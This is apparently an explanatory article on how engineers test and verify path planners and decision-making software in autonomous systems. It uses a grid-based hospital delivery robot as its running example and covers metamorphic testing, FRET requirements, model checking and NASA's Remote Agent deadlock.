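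Suppose a programming mistake makes the search explore the most recently numbered cell next instead of the one that has waited longest. The program still finds a five-move route on the map with two beds and still reports no route on the map with three, and coverage is still full. But on an empty floor, the robot goes all the way round the edge to get from the south-west corner to the north-west corner, taking eight moves instead of two.

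Even without a mistake, much of Controller B's behaviour depends on data. A slightly higher penalty for busy cells can send the robot to the other side of the building with no change to the code. If the map cannot represent a wet floor, there may be no code for wet floors for a coverage tool to report as untested.

Tests of driving software show a similar pattern. In a six-hour run described in *DriveFuzz* (2022), code coverage of the Autoware driving system levelled off at about 32%. The car kept behaving in new ways after that, and some runs ended in collisions or speeding. Much of the code that never ran, such as the graphical interface, was irrelevant to the tests. In *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022), eight generated junctions covered nearly as much of Baidu Apollo's planning code as a large map of San Francisco did.

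Kim and colleagues, however, used coverage of Apollo's planner as evidence that their scenarios were diverse. This is reasonable for a planner whose code has separate sections for different driving situations, because an unexecuted section may point to a situation the tests missed. It works less well for Controller B, which handles every arrangement of beds with the same few lines. The Department of Defense calls code coverage an important measure for software components, but warns that it may not show whether a whole autonomous system has been tested enough.

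Some researchers measure the planner's data instead. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) argues that a planner's behaviour depends more on computed numbers than on logical branches. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), that paper's planner compares its options using six parameters for concerns such as safety and comfort, and "weight coverage" measures how many of the parameters' possible configurations the tests cover. The survey also describes "route coverage", which measures how many features of a map the tests have explored. Either measure would show that two maps are not enough, but the survey notes that researchers still have to work out how to apply such measures to other planners.

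### One requirement in four forms

Suppose the hospital begins with "the robot shall deliver medicine promptly and avoid obstacles". Engineers could make this testable in several ways.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Property of the outcome | Whenever the map contains a route to the destination through free cells, the controller shall return one within a second, and no other such route shall have fewer moves |
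| Structured language | Upon delivery_requested Robot shall within 300 seconds satisfy at_destination. Robot shall always satisfy !in_blocked_cell |
| Declared operating conditions | On a dry floor with an accurate map, at most 20 blocked cells and a route that stays open, the robot shall arrive within 300 seconds |
| Goal with ranked constraints | The robot shall never enter a blocked cell. Subject to that, it shall enter as few busy cells as possible. Subject to both, it shall use as few moves as possible |

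The structured version is in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that engineers write in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). The exclamation mark means "not".

**Properties of outcomes.** The Department of Defense advises writers to concentrate on what a system should do, and to specify the method only if it is a real requirement. The outcome version follows this advice and allows any search algorithm, but the back-and-forth algorithm and the program with the exploration mistake would both fail it.

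In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four projects in which they wrote requirements in FRET. The results suggest that solvers do need a different kind of requirement. All 42 requirements for an aircraft engine controller began with a triggering condition, like the rows in Controller A's table. Only one of the 28 requirements for a rover that plans routes on a grid, much like Controller B, had a triggering condition. Most of the others stated what must hold in general, such as that the battery is never empty. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same researchers worked on all the projects and used different versions of FRET.

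The main weakness of outcome properties is that their writers can still leave something out. For example, the shortest route might go through a waiting room full of patients. Such omissions may matter more for a solver than for a table, because a solver searches for the best option its constraints allow, and that may be one the writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A tester also needs a way to find the length of the shortest route.

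**Structured languages.** Each FRETISH sentence names a component and a required response, and may add a condition, a mode of operation, a time limit or a probability. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. In simplified form, the robot's two rules become

G (delivery_requested → F[0,300] at_destination)

G (¬ in_blocked_cell)

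where G means "at every moment", F[0,300] means "at some moment in the next 300 seconds", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis. Over ten weeks, they rewrote these in FRETISH and spent about ten hours discussing unclear ones with an expert on the robot. Some requirements split into several and others turned out to be the same, which left 117 distinct ones. Of these, 82 required either that a response be immediate or that one thing happen before another.

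The researchers had to replace vague words with numbers based on the expert's laboratory experience. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. Testers can check that figure, but a robot that misses one potential collision in ten would pass the test. A precise requirement can still be a bad one, but stating the number at least lets a safety engineer object to it.

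FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements. For the dressing robot, it found that one rule required immediate confirmation of a command in ambiguous or risky situations, while two others required the robot to use more than one means of communication first. This contradiction resembles the one in the robot arm's rules, but a program found it. The checker also revealed missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. It timed out on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities, which FRET has only recently begun to support through work such as *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025).

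The delivery robot's two rules can conflict similarly. If beds cut off the ward, no robot can arrive in time without entering a blocked cell. The engineers would have to assume that a route stays open, or allow another response, such as calling a porter.

FRETISH also has no direct way to write "for every cell" or "for every route". Farrell and colleagues needed extra variables to work around this in seven of the rover's requirements. The outcome version of the delivery requirement compares the chosen route with every other route, so it would be awkward to write in FRETISH.

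**Declared operating conditions.** The third version includes K in the requirement. A failure on a wet floor no longer violates the requirement, and the tester knows which maps to use. But the hospital has to keep the floor dry, or the robot has to recognise a wet floor and stop. Engineers can also make the conditions so narrow that the requirement is easy to meet and of little use. The Department of Defense cautions that restricting the conditions to simplify a requirement may make the specification inadequate.

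*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) goes further and proposes using a probability model of the environment as a requirements document. For the hospital, the model might include the probability that a bed blocks each corridor, and testers would draw their maps from it. This would produce realistic tests, but somebody has to estimate the probabilities and keep them up to date. The hospital would still have to decide what counts as a good route.

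**Goals with ranked constraints.** The last version tells the designers what to do when goals conflict, but the ranking can have extreme results. Suppose one route takes 12 moves and enters a single busy cell, while another takes 60 moves and enters none. The robot must take the 60-move route, because no reduction in moves can make up for entering one busy cell. If the engineers instead gave each busy cell a weight of 3 and each quiet cell a weight of 1, the routes would total 14 and 60. The robot would then take the shorter route, but the engineers would have to justify the weight of 3.

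Jureta points out another difficulty with such requirements. An engineer can check whether a specification meets the mandatory requirements by looking at that specification alone, but has to compare it with others to check that it is the best available. Similarly, a tester can see from the map and the route that the robot avoided every blocked cell, but needs to know about the other possible routes to say whether it could have avoided a busy cell.

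## How a tester judges an answer that nobody wrote down

A tester who has to consider every other possible route before judging one is facing the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an observed response is acceptable, and many programs have no practical one. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies that software has learned, traces the problem to a 1982 paper by Elaine Weyuker. Controller A doesn't have this problem because the right-hand column of its table is the oracle.

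For Controller B, the tester often has no expected result, because finding one would mean solving the same problem. Several responses may also be acceptable. On the small floor with two beds in column 3, one five-move route starts south and another starts east. A tester who had written down only the southern route would wrongly fail a controller that went east. The problem is worse for AI agents, which often have a range of acceptable behaviours rather than a single correct output, according to *AgentAssay* (2026). When Song and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, there was no standard for which oracle to use to decide whether an autonomous system had passed a test.

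Testers therefore use partial oracles, which can show that some answers are wrong without supplying the right ones. Three faulty versions of Controller B help to show what each kind of oracle catches:

- the newest-first version has the search mistake that full code coverage missed, exploring the most recently numbered cell next;
- the blind version ignores beds and plans as if every cell were free;
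- the stale-map version searches correctly, but its map still shows a bed that a porter removed last week.

### Checking an answer without finding it

The tester's program checks a route by following it one move at a time. It confirms that each new cell is on the floor, next to the previous one and free, and that the last cell is the destination. Planning researchers call programs that check plans in general this way "plan validators". One of them, VAL, reads a description of the possible actions, a starting situation, a goal and a plan. It then simulates the plan, confirming that each action is possible before applying it and that the goal holds at the end. Testers of the planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft also used an automatic checker.

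For a single route on a floor of 100 cells, checking saves little work because the search is quick. It saves far more on harder problems. A robot with 20 deliveries, each with a deadline, could make them in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) different orders, but checking that one proposed order meets every deadline takes about 20 additions and 20 comparisons.

This check catches the blind version as soon as a bed lies on its route. It misses the newest-first version, whose routes are legal but sometimes far too long. It also can't verify the controller's report that no route exists.

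The tester can fill both gaps if the controller also outputs the numbers its search wrote in the cells. Suppose the robot's cell has a 0, the destination has a 5, and the numbers in neighbouring free cells never differ by more than 1. One move can then raise the number by at most 1, so every route needs at least five moves, and a legal route of five moves must be a shortest one. If the search stopped before numbering every free cell, the tester gives the unnumbered cells the destination's number before comparing neighbours. On a floor of 10 by 10 cells, the tester has to compare at most 180 pairs of neighbours.

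On the small floor without beds, the newest-first version fails this check when it plans a route from the south-west corner to the north-west corner. It writes an 8 in the destination and a 1 in the cell next to it.

A tester can also use the numbers to confirm that there is no route. With three beds in column 3, the search assigns numbers to the six cells in columns 1 and 2. None of these cells has a free neighbour without a number, so the robot has no way out.

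These arguments hold however the controller arrived at its numbers, so the tester doesn't have to trust the search program. But for the 20 deliveries, nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof that one order is the best.

All these checks also depend on which map the tester uses. The stale-map version passes them if the tester uses the controller's own map, even though its routes sometimes go round a bed that is no longer there.

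### Comparing two solvers

The tester can also give the same problem to a second solver and compare the answers, which is called differential testing. The second solver can be much slower than Controller B, because the tester can leave it running overnight. The tester should compare the lengths of the routes instead of the individual moves, since two correct solvers may choose different routes of the same length. If the lengths differ, the tester checks whether the shorter route is legal. If it is, the solver with the longer route is wrong.

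A second solver can also show whether a task was possible at all. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, tested agents that had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. They generated combinations of grid and task in batches of 10,000, and a separate search program looked for a safe route in each combination. On average, about 6,815 per batch had none. An agent with an accurate model completed all of the roughly 3,185 possible tasks, but without the second solver, a tester might have blamed it for failing the rest.

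The researchers also tested three agents with deliberate defects. One had a model that left out lava, one received no penalty for entering it, and one had both defects. Each failed about 2,138 of the possible tasks, or roughly two-thirds.

Differential testing cannot reveal an error that both solvers share. Mehta and colleagues kept the search program separate from the agent's model, but used the same simulator to work out the effects of actions for both. If the simulator were wrong about where the lava was, the search program and the agent could both choose a route straight through it. Likewise, the answers from the stale-map version of Controller B would match those of any solver that read the same map.

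Independently written programs are likely to share errors, as Knight and Leveson found with 27 versions of one program. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expect machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways. A tester will therefore learn little when two such machines agree.

### Comparing related runs

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, needs only one solver. The tester runs it on two related problems and checks whether the answers are related as they should be. *MetaSpace* (2026), which applies the method to agents that navigate by sight, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.2. If the program's two answers differ by more than a small rounding error, the program is wrong.

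*Gimitest* defines a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule that holds for all inputs x and y:

rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs are related by rᵢ, the outputs must be related by rₒ. Two rules of this form apply to Controller B when every move costs the same.

**Adding a bed cannot shorten the shortest route.** Here y is map x with one more bed. Any route that is free on y is also free on x, so the shortest route on x is at most as long as the one on y. If y has no route, the tester counts the length as infinite. The tester can get many tests from one map by continuing to add beds and checking that the shortest route never gets shorter.

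**Swapping the start and the destination leaves the length unchanged.** The robot can drive any route backwards in the same number of moves.

The swap rule needs care when moves have different weights. Suppose entering a busy cell adds 3 to a route's total and entering a quiet cell adds 1. A robot's trip from a quiet pharmacy to a busy ward includes entering the ward, while the return trip includes entering the pharmacy instead. The outward total is 2 higher, so the tester has to allow for that difference. No such simple correction works if a ramp takes more energy to climb than to descend.

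Both rules can expose the newest-first version. These are its results on the small floor, which starts with no beds:

| Journey | Change | Length before | Length after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1, row 1 to column 1, row 3 | Add a bed in column 2, row 1 | 8 | 2 | Fail |
| Column 1, row 1 to column 1, row 3 | Swap start and destination | 8 | 8 | Pass |
| Column 2, row 1 to column 1, row 3 | Swap start and destination | 3 | 7 | Fail |

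In the first test, the bed blocks the start of the long way round, so the program finds the direct route by chance. In the second, the program makes the same mistake in both directions, so the swap rule doesn't detect it. The tester therefore needs several rules and many pairs of maps.

The blind version satisfies both rules on every map. Its route length always equals the distance on an empty floor, which does not change when somebody adds a bed or swaps the two ends. A sine program that returned 0 for every input would also pass its test. The stale-map version satisfies both rules too, because it finds the shortest routes on a floor with one extra bed.

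| Faulty version | Checking that the route is legal | Second solver with the same map | Metamorphic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first | Misses | Catches | Catch |
| Blind | Catches | Catches | Miss |
| Stale-map | Misses | Misses | Miss |

### What testers have found with metamorphic relations

In *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) combined metamorphic testing with model-based testing, in which a program generates test cases from a model. *Automated Specification Extraction and Testing of Autonomous Systems* describes using this combination to generate large numbers of tests for a simulated drone.

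The method can also distinguish failures caused by bad decisions from unavoidable ones. A car may crash because traffic left it no way out, and a tester should not blame its software for that. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, studied neural networks that had learned to play three simple games, including one about driving on a two-lane road. They compared how a network did in one situation with how it did in an easier one, such as the same road with one car removed. If the network does worse in the easier situation, it must have made a mistake there.

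The proof is short. Let P(s) be the network's probability of failing from s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Since t is easier, P\*(t) is no higher than P\*(s). If the network fails more often on t, then

P(t) > P(s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t)

so some other policy would fail less often on t than the network does.

Eniser and colleagues compared each situation with up to 500 slightly easier or harder ones, and found thousands of distinct mistakes even in well-trained networks. They kept the changes small because a network that copes with a hard situation will probably cope with a much easier one. To save time, they mostly compared single runs with the same random events, such as the same behaviour by other cars. This is less conclusive than comparing probabilities, since a decision that leads to a crash in one run may still be the best choice on average. They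 report that most of the situations they flagged this way contained real mistakes.

Earlier work relied on handwritten rules for making a situation easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) generated such rules automatically for planning problems. The resulting oracles found mistakes much faster than oracles that searched for a better solution, and combining the two kinds almost always worked best.

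More recent work looks for plans that succeed but waste effort. *Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (2024) describes this as largely unexplored, although researchers had already studied whether planners produce valid plans. *MET-MAPF* tested programs that plan paths for several agents at once. It found violations that testers would miss if they checked only whether the agents completed their mission, and different metamorphic relations exposed different violations.

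In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four neural-network planners that look for objects in simulated homes. One planner took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers gave it an extra intermediate goal.

Wu and colleagues used four relations, with 200 original tests and 200 changed ones for each. None of these changes should make the journey shorter:

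- sending the agent towards a different object for the first quarter of the journey;
- replacing one of its actions halfway through;
- narrowing its field of view;
- changing the lighting or the materials in the room.

On average, the changed journey was shorter in 31.9% of tests. The highest rate was 67.2%, for one planner on short journeys that began with a detour.

These figures show that the planners often took longer routes than necessary, but not how often they made bad decisions. Unlike Controller B, the agents had no map and had to explore. Wu and colleagues explain that a detour sometimes helped because the agent saw more of the home on the way. A journey can also be shorter by luck. If new lighting changed an agent's path at random, with no effect on average, the changed journey would still be shorter in about half of the tests. The actual rates for changes of lighting and materials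 were 34% to 41%, depending on the planner. To separate poor planning from luck, testers could run each case many times and compare the averages.

Researchers have also used the method on other kinds of robots. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues) tests the software that assigns work to delivery robots. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues) tests robots whose AI models turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

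### Judging behaviour against norms

A correct route is only part of a good delivery. Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, proposed a "normative oracle", which scores a system's behaviour against standards that people set beforehand. It has three parts, which they compare to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the delivery robot, the answer key might include a norm that the robot should turn back no more than twice on one journey. The grader would be a program that uses the robot's log to count how many times it turned back, and the score would be how many of those times exceeded the limit of two.

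A normative oracle can score behaviour after the fact without knowing the ideal response. As Tate and colleagues point out, getting stuck in rough terrain is easy to recognise as bad, even though a good path may be hard to choose.

In their companion volume, Tate and colleagues describe oracles at three levels. At the lowest level, engineers check details of the design, such as the voltage in a circuit. At the highest, they check whether the system completed its task safely and legally. Both are close to what testers already do. The middle level covers questions such as whether a driverless car hesitates too long at a green light, or brakes in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Tate and colleagues expect oracles at this level to be the hardest to write and the most useful.

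The norm against turning back belongs to the middle level, and it can reveal problems that the route checks miss. One example is the journey that never ends because somebody keeps moving the gap in a row of beds. Every route is legal and as short as possible, but the journey would score badly against the norm. The score alone does not show that the controller chose its routes badly, since no route would have worked, but it gives the designers a reason to add a response, such as calling a porter after the third turn.

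People still have to agree on the norms, which is difficult for the same reasons that writing requirements is. For example, a limit of two turns could penalise a robot that sensibly backs out of the way of three emergency trolleys. Tate and colleagues expect some norms to need the judgement of human experts, who may disagree. They propose a framework for future work, so they do not measure how well such oracles perform.

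They also suggest using the oracles throughout development. If engineers repair a fault, the relevant oracle stops reporting it, and no other oracle reports a new one, this suggests that the engineers understand why the system behaves as it does. If repairs keep failing or causing new faults, the engineers probably don't understand the system's behavior.

### Looking inside the system

None of the route checks caught the stale-map version when they used that version's own map. A tester could catch it by comparing the map with the actual floor. This is a simple case of instrumenting a system's reasoning, where the system records its internal steps and the tester checks them as well as the final response.

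Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers need this information to find the cause of a bad decision. They separate perception, reasoning and the choice of an action. Suppose the delivery robot takes a long detour round an empty corridor. Its camera may have mistaken a shadow for a bed, which is a failure of perception. Its map may be right but its search missed the direct route, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it may have found both routes and picked the one that ranks lower under the hospital's priorities, which is a bad choice. The robot would move the same way in each case, but the engineers would have to repair a different part.

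They also distinguish an incorrect model from an incomplete one. The stale map is incorrect because it disagrees with the floor. A map that cannot mark a cell as wet is incomplete, even if everything on it is true. Engineers can correct the stale map by updating it, but they may need a new sensor to detect the wet floor.

One of Sparrow and colleagues' examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian at night in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid them. While the official investigation was still under way, Sparrow and colleagues listed possible explanations for illustration. The car might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged their position. It might have predicted that they would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to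 the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid frequent false alarms. Investigators need a record of the car's internal model to tell these explanations apart.

Such records are easy to read when they come from Controller B, because its model is a map. A more complex system may describe its surroundings in a form that people cannot easily compare with reality. Testers also have to decide which errors matter, because an error that is harmless on one mission may be serious on another.

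Some systems have no such model to inspect. Tate's example is PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. Researchers worked out which parts of each image influenced the steering most. The road surface had almost no influence, and the steering depended mostly on other features. That finding is useful, but PilotNet has no internal model of the terrain that a tester could compare with the real terrain.

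### Whether reasons extrapolate

Tate argues that testers should check why a system behaves correctly, "because the reasons extrapolate" to untested situations. If he is right, instrumentation could help with the main difficulty of testing a solver, which is that most maps are never tried.

The newest-first version offers some support. On the small floor with two beds, it finds a five-move route, as the correct version does, so a tester who sees only the route will pass both. The logs, however, show that the correct version explores all three cells numbered 1 before any cell numbered 2, while the newest-first version explores only one cell numbered 1 before moving to a cell numbered 2. Breadth-first search finds shortest routes because it explores cells in order of distance, so the tester can see from the log that the faulty version found this route by luck and will go wrong elsewhere.

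A tester who looks only at results can even rank agents with deliberate defects above one without them. Mehta and colleagues also tested four agents that steered a simulated aircraft away from another one. The agent without deliberate defects failed about 263 of nearly 10,000 possible tasks. The other three, which had deliberate defects in their models or rewards, failed only between 96 and 125, and the one with the most defects failed the fewest.

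Tate argues in a briefing that good results do not extrapolate by themselves but good reasons do, and offers no experiment to support this. The Department of Defense warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, which is consistent with the first half of the argument but does not establish the second.

An explanation of why a system works applies to new cases only if its assumptions hold there. Breadth-first search finds a shortest route on any map, provided that the map is right and every move counts the same. If the floor is wet, the same search can send the robot through a puddle. The explanation still helps the tester decide where to look for failures. For example, PilotNet relies on features beside the road, so a tester might try it where snow hides them.

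The program must also keep following the same procedure in runs the tester hasn't tried, and a log doesn't cover those runs. If Controller B could store only 50 blocked cells, a log from a floor with ten beds would still show it searching correctly and for the right reasons.

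## Verifying the solver instead of its responses

If engineers prove that Controller B's search procedure works on any map, the proof covers every route the procedure will compute, not just the single run recorded in a log. They then do not need to test the procedure on a sample of maps.

Such a proof needs support from other evidence. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe how they tested a planner that flew on a NASA spacecraft. They say that a planner's plans will be correct if its domain model entails the requirements and the planner enforces the model. For Controller B, engineers therefore have three things to verify:

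- the algorithm, which must find routes that are correct according to the map;
- the domain model, which must match the hospital closely enough;
- the code, which must carry out the algorithm.

### A proof for every map

A planner is sound if every plan it returns works according to its domain model. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever the model allows one. It also has to finish within a time limit.

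Engineers can prove that Controller B is sound by showing that each numbered cell's number is the length of a legal route from the robot to that cell. This is true at the start, because the robot's own cell has a 0. After that, the search numbers a new cell only while exploring a neighbour that already has a number, say k, and only after checking that the new cell is on the floor and free. It writes k + 1 in the new cell, which is correct because the robot can reach the neighbour in k legal moves and the new cell in one more. The statement stays true however long the search runs, so any route that the controller returns is legal on its map.

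Completeness follows by contradiction. Suppose a route exists, but the search runs out of cells to explore without numbering the destination. The first cell on that route has a number and the last does not, so somewhere on the route a numbered cell comes just before an unnumbered one. But the search explored every numbered cell, and exploring a cell means numbering all its free neighbours, so the unnumbered cell would have a number, which is a contradiction.

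The time limit is easy to establish because the search explores each of the 100 cells at most once and therefore checks no more than 400 neighbours.

None of these arguments depends on the order in which the search explores cells, so the newest-first version is also sound and complete, even though it sometimes returns a longer route than necessary. Engineers who stopped here would approve it. They need another proof to show that the routes are shortest. Suppose a cell C is d moves away and all the nearer cells have the right numbers. The cell before C on a shortest route is then numbered d − 1. Breadth-first search explores lower-numbered cells first, so it explores that cell before any cell numbered d or more, and C cannot get a number above d. The proof fails for the newest-first version because it does not explore cells in this order.

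Soundness can also help verify bans. If the map marks every cell in an operating theatre as permanently blocked, a sound solver will never return a route that enters a theatre. The hospital can confirm this for every journey by checking the 100 entries in the map. Keeping the robot out of the theatres still depends on the robot following its routes and the theatres being where the map shows them.

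The engineers proved that Controller B's routes are legal on the map, but if the map is wrong, a legal route can still be blocked on the real floor. On the small floor with beds in rows 2 and 3 of column 3, every route east goes through row 1 of that column. If somebody parks a third bed there and the map does not show it, Controller B returns the same five-move route as before, which leads straight into the bed. Completeness also holds only for the map. If the map shows three beds and a porter has removed one, the controller reports that no route exists when the robot could get through.

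To conclude that a route is legal on the real floor, engineers also need the map to match the floor and to keep matching it until the robot arrives. If they cannot make the map perfect, they can choose which way it errs. Showing every doubtful cell as blocked keeps the routes legal but causes some unnecessary detours.

### Proving that an answer will come in time

Controller B's time limit is easy to prove because the floor is small. If a robot has 20 deliveries to put in order, a search that may have to try every order is complete but too slow when the first delivery is due in ten minutes. Smith and colleagues' planner had the same problem. Its search space grew exponentially, so they accepted that there would always be some inputs for which a plan existed but the planner could not find it in time.

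Some optimisation problems allow a much better guarantee. Suppose the robot uses model predictive control to choose its next few motor voltages. Each voltage has an upper and a lower limit, and the cost is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The gradient method starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. In each round it moves the voltages a short way downhill, then brings any that exceed a limit back to that limit. With a suitable step size, the distance from the best answer after k rounds satisfies

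distance² ≤ (1 − m/L)ᵏ × D²

where m and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the bowl, and D is the greatest possible distance between the first guess and the best answer. If m/L is 0.1, D is 10 volts and the controller needs to be within 0.01 volts, then 0.9ᵏ must be at most one in a million, so 132 rounds are always enough. If a round never takes more than 20 microseconds, the answer arrives within 2.7 milliseconds. Engineers can work all this out before the robot moves.

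The bound depends on the shape of the problem. If the robot has to pass a bed on the left or the right, both paths may be good, but the path halfway between them hits the bed. The problem is no longer shaped like a single bowl, and the gradient method may return a poor answer or fail to find a legal one. Engineers can still stop the solver after a fixed number of rounds, but they need a safe response for when it has no usable answer.

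### Checking every decision an agent can make

The robot also makes decisions about its routes, such as when to plan again and when to call a porter. These decisions depend on far fewer facts than the routes do, so engineers can often check them all with a model checker. This program explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of steps that violates a stated property.

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and colleagues have applied model checking to "rational agents", programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. They put the agent in an unrestricted environment, where its sensors may report anything at any time. Suppose the delivery robot's agent has four yes-or-no beliefs: it has a fault, it is at its destination, it has a route, and the next cell is blocked. At every step, the model checker tries all 16 combinations and checks, for example,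 that the agent never unlocks the drawer while it believes it has a fault. The checker needs to visit each distinct state only once, so a finite search can cover journeys of any length.

The verification result depends on what the agent believes, which may be wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly believes it has reached the ward will unlock its drawer in a corridor, even though its decisions passed the check.

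Engineers also have to connect the decisions to physical movement. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), techniques that model the two together scale poorly as the decisions become more complex. The paper's method model-checks the decisions, analyses the movement separately and combines the results. For the delivery robot, a model checker might show that the agent always brakes when it believes an obstacle is within 1 metre. A separate calculation might show that the robot, travelling at 0.5 metres per second, covers 0.1 metres before the brakes respond and another 0.25 metres before it stops. Together, these results show that the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle, provided that its sensors detect the obstacle in time. Fisher, Webster and colleagues combined model checking with flight simulation to gather evidence for certifying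 unmanned aircraft.

Model checking becomes impractical when there are too many states, and adding the map of the floor would multiply the number of states by 2⁹⁸. Engineers can avoid this by replacing the route planner with a stand-in that may return either a route or "no route" at any time. If the agent behaves properly with the stand-in, it will also behave properly whichever answer the real planner gives, but the engineers have to verify the routes separately.

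For some software, a set of tests can be as conclusive as a model checker. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) calls a set of tests complete if every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one. This holds only under certain hypotheses, typically about how many internal states the program has and what kinds of mistake it might contain, which engineers can check by analysing the source code. The paper's example is a controller that makes a freight train accelerate, coast or brake. Its inputs include positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, but engineers can group them into a finite number of classes.

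This gives testers a justification for grouping, which they lacked for Controller B's maps. It suits the train controller because the controller has only three outputs and explicit conditions determine which one it gives. A route planner's maps are harder to divide into a manageable number of classes.

### Testing the Remote Agent's planner

In May 1999, NASA handed control of its Deep Space 1 spacecraft to software called the Remote Agent for about two days in total, the first time an AI agent had controlled one of the agency's spacecraft. A planner worked out what the spacecraft should do, an executive carried out the plan, and a third component diagnosed faults. The planner's goals included firing the ion engine for long periods and photographing asteroids to determine the spacecraft's position. Nobody would be able to check a plan before the executive began to carry it out.

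Smith and colleagues wanted to prove that the domain model entailed the requirements, but thought this was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case. They tested the planner instead. They described its inputs with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time and whether the camera was on, and chose tests that covered every pair of selected values. Failures were hard to diagnose because these tests differed from one another in many ways, so the team added tests that each changed one value in a case known to produce a valid plan.

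The team also wrote a program to check the plans against two sets of rules. The first was translated automatically from the domain model into logic. A plan that broke one of these rules showed that the planner was not enforcing its model. But a plan could obey a faulty model, so the team wrote the second set as separate requirements and asked spacecraft experts to review them in English. A plan that obeyed the model but broke one of these requirements pointed to a mistake in the model. Another check recorded whether the planner had finished in time.

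Changing one value at a time exposed 104 bugs, and testing pairs exposed another 25. Other tests, along with chance discoveries during development, added 64. The two main sets of tests found 88% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or to no plan in time, but only about half of those in the planning engine and the interfaces. One bug that they missed, which the team found by luck, depended on three quantities at once: how long the ion engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn, and how soon it had to take its next photographs.

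Even with automatic checking, 289 tests took six work-weeks, mostly because people had to diagnose failures and update the tests whenever the software changed. The team therefore concentrated on the goals that the mission expected to use. Shortly before the experiment, the mission replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to search harder and sometimes ran out of time. The team identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail at 0.5% of possible start times.

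The planner had no faults in flight. Smith and colleagues drew only cautious conclusions from this because they had no objective measure of its reliability and thought their tests probably had gaps.

### The deadlock

The executive did fail. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that a model checker had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive two years earlier.

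In 1997, their group at NASA modelled part of the executive to check it with SPIN, a model checker. This part ran several tasks at once and used a table of locks to prevent conflicts, such as one task turning a camera on while another turned it off. The group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then explored up to 200,000 states in no more than 20 seconds.

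They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that a task is terminated if something it relies on stops being true. They found five errors. One was only an inefficiency, but the other four could occur when tasks interrupted each other at the wrong moment. The programmers said testing would probably not have found them.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. on Tuesday it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then a command failed to run. The executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is called a deadlock. It happened like this:

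| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a new signal and finds none | |
| 2 | | Sends a signal |
| 3 | Starts waiting for a signal, having missed the one in step 2 | |
| 4 | | Starts waiting for a signal from task 1 |

If task 2 had sent its signal slightly earlier or later, task 1 would have received it. The fix is to make checking and waiting a single operation that no other task can interrupt.

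Engineers found the cause by Tuesday afternoon. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a six-hour scenario and completed the remaining objectives. The team had written a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the problem was very unlikely to recur.

More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had not produced the deadlock. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test runs only one of them, while a model checker tries them all. Repeating the test may not help much, because the same computer tends to run the tasks in similar orders.

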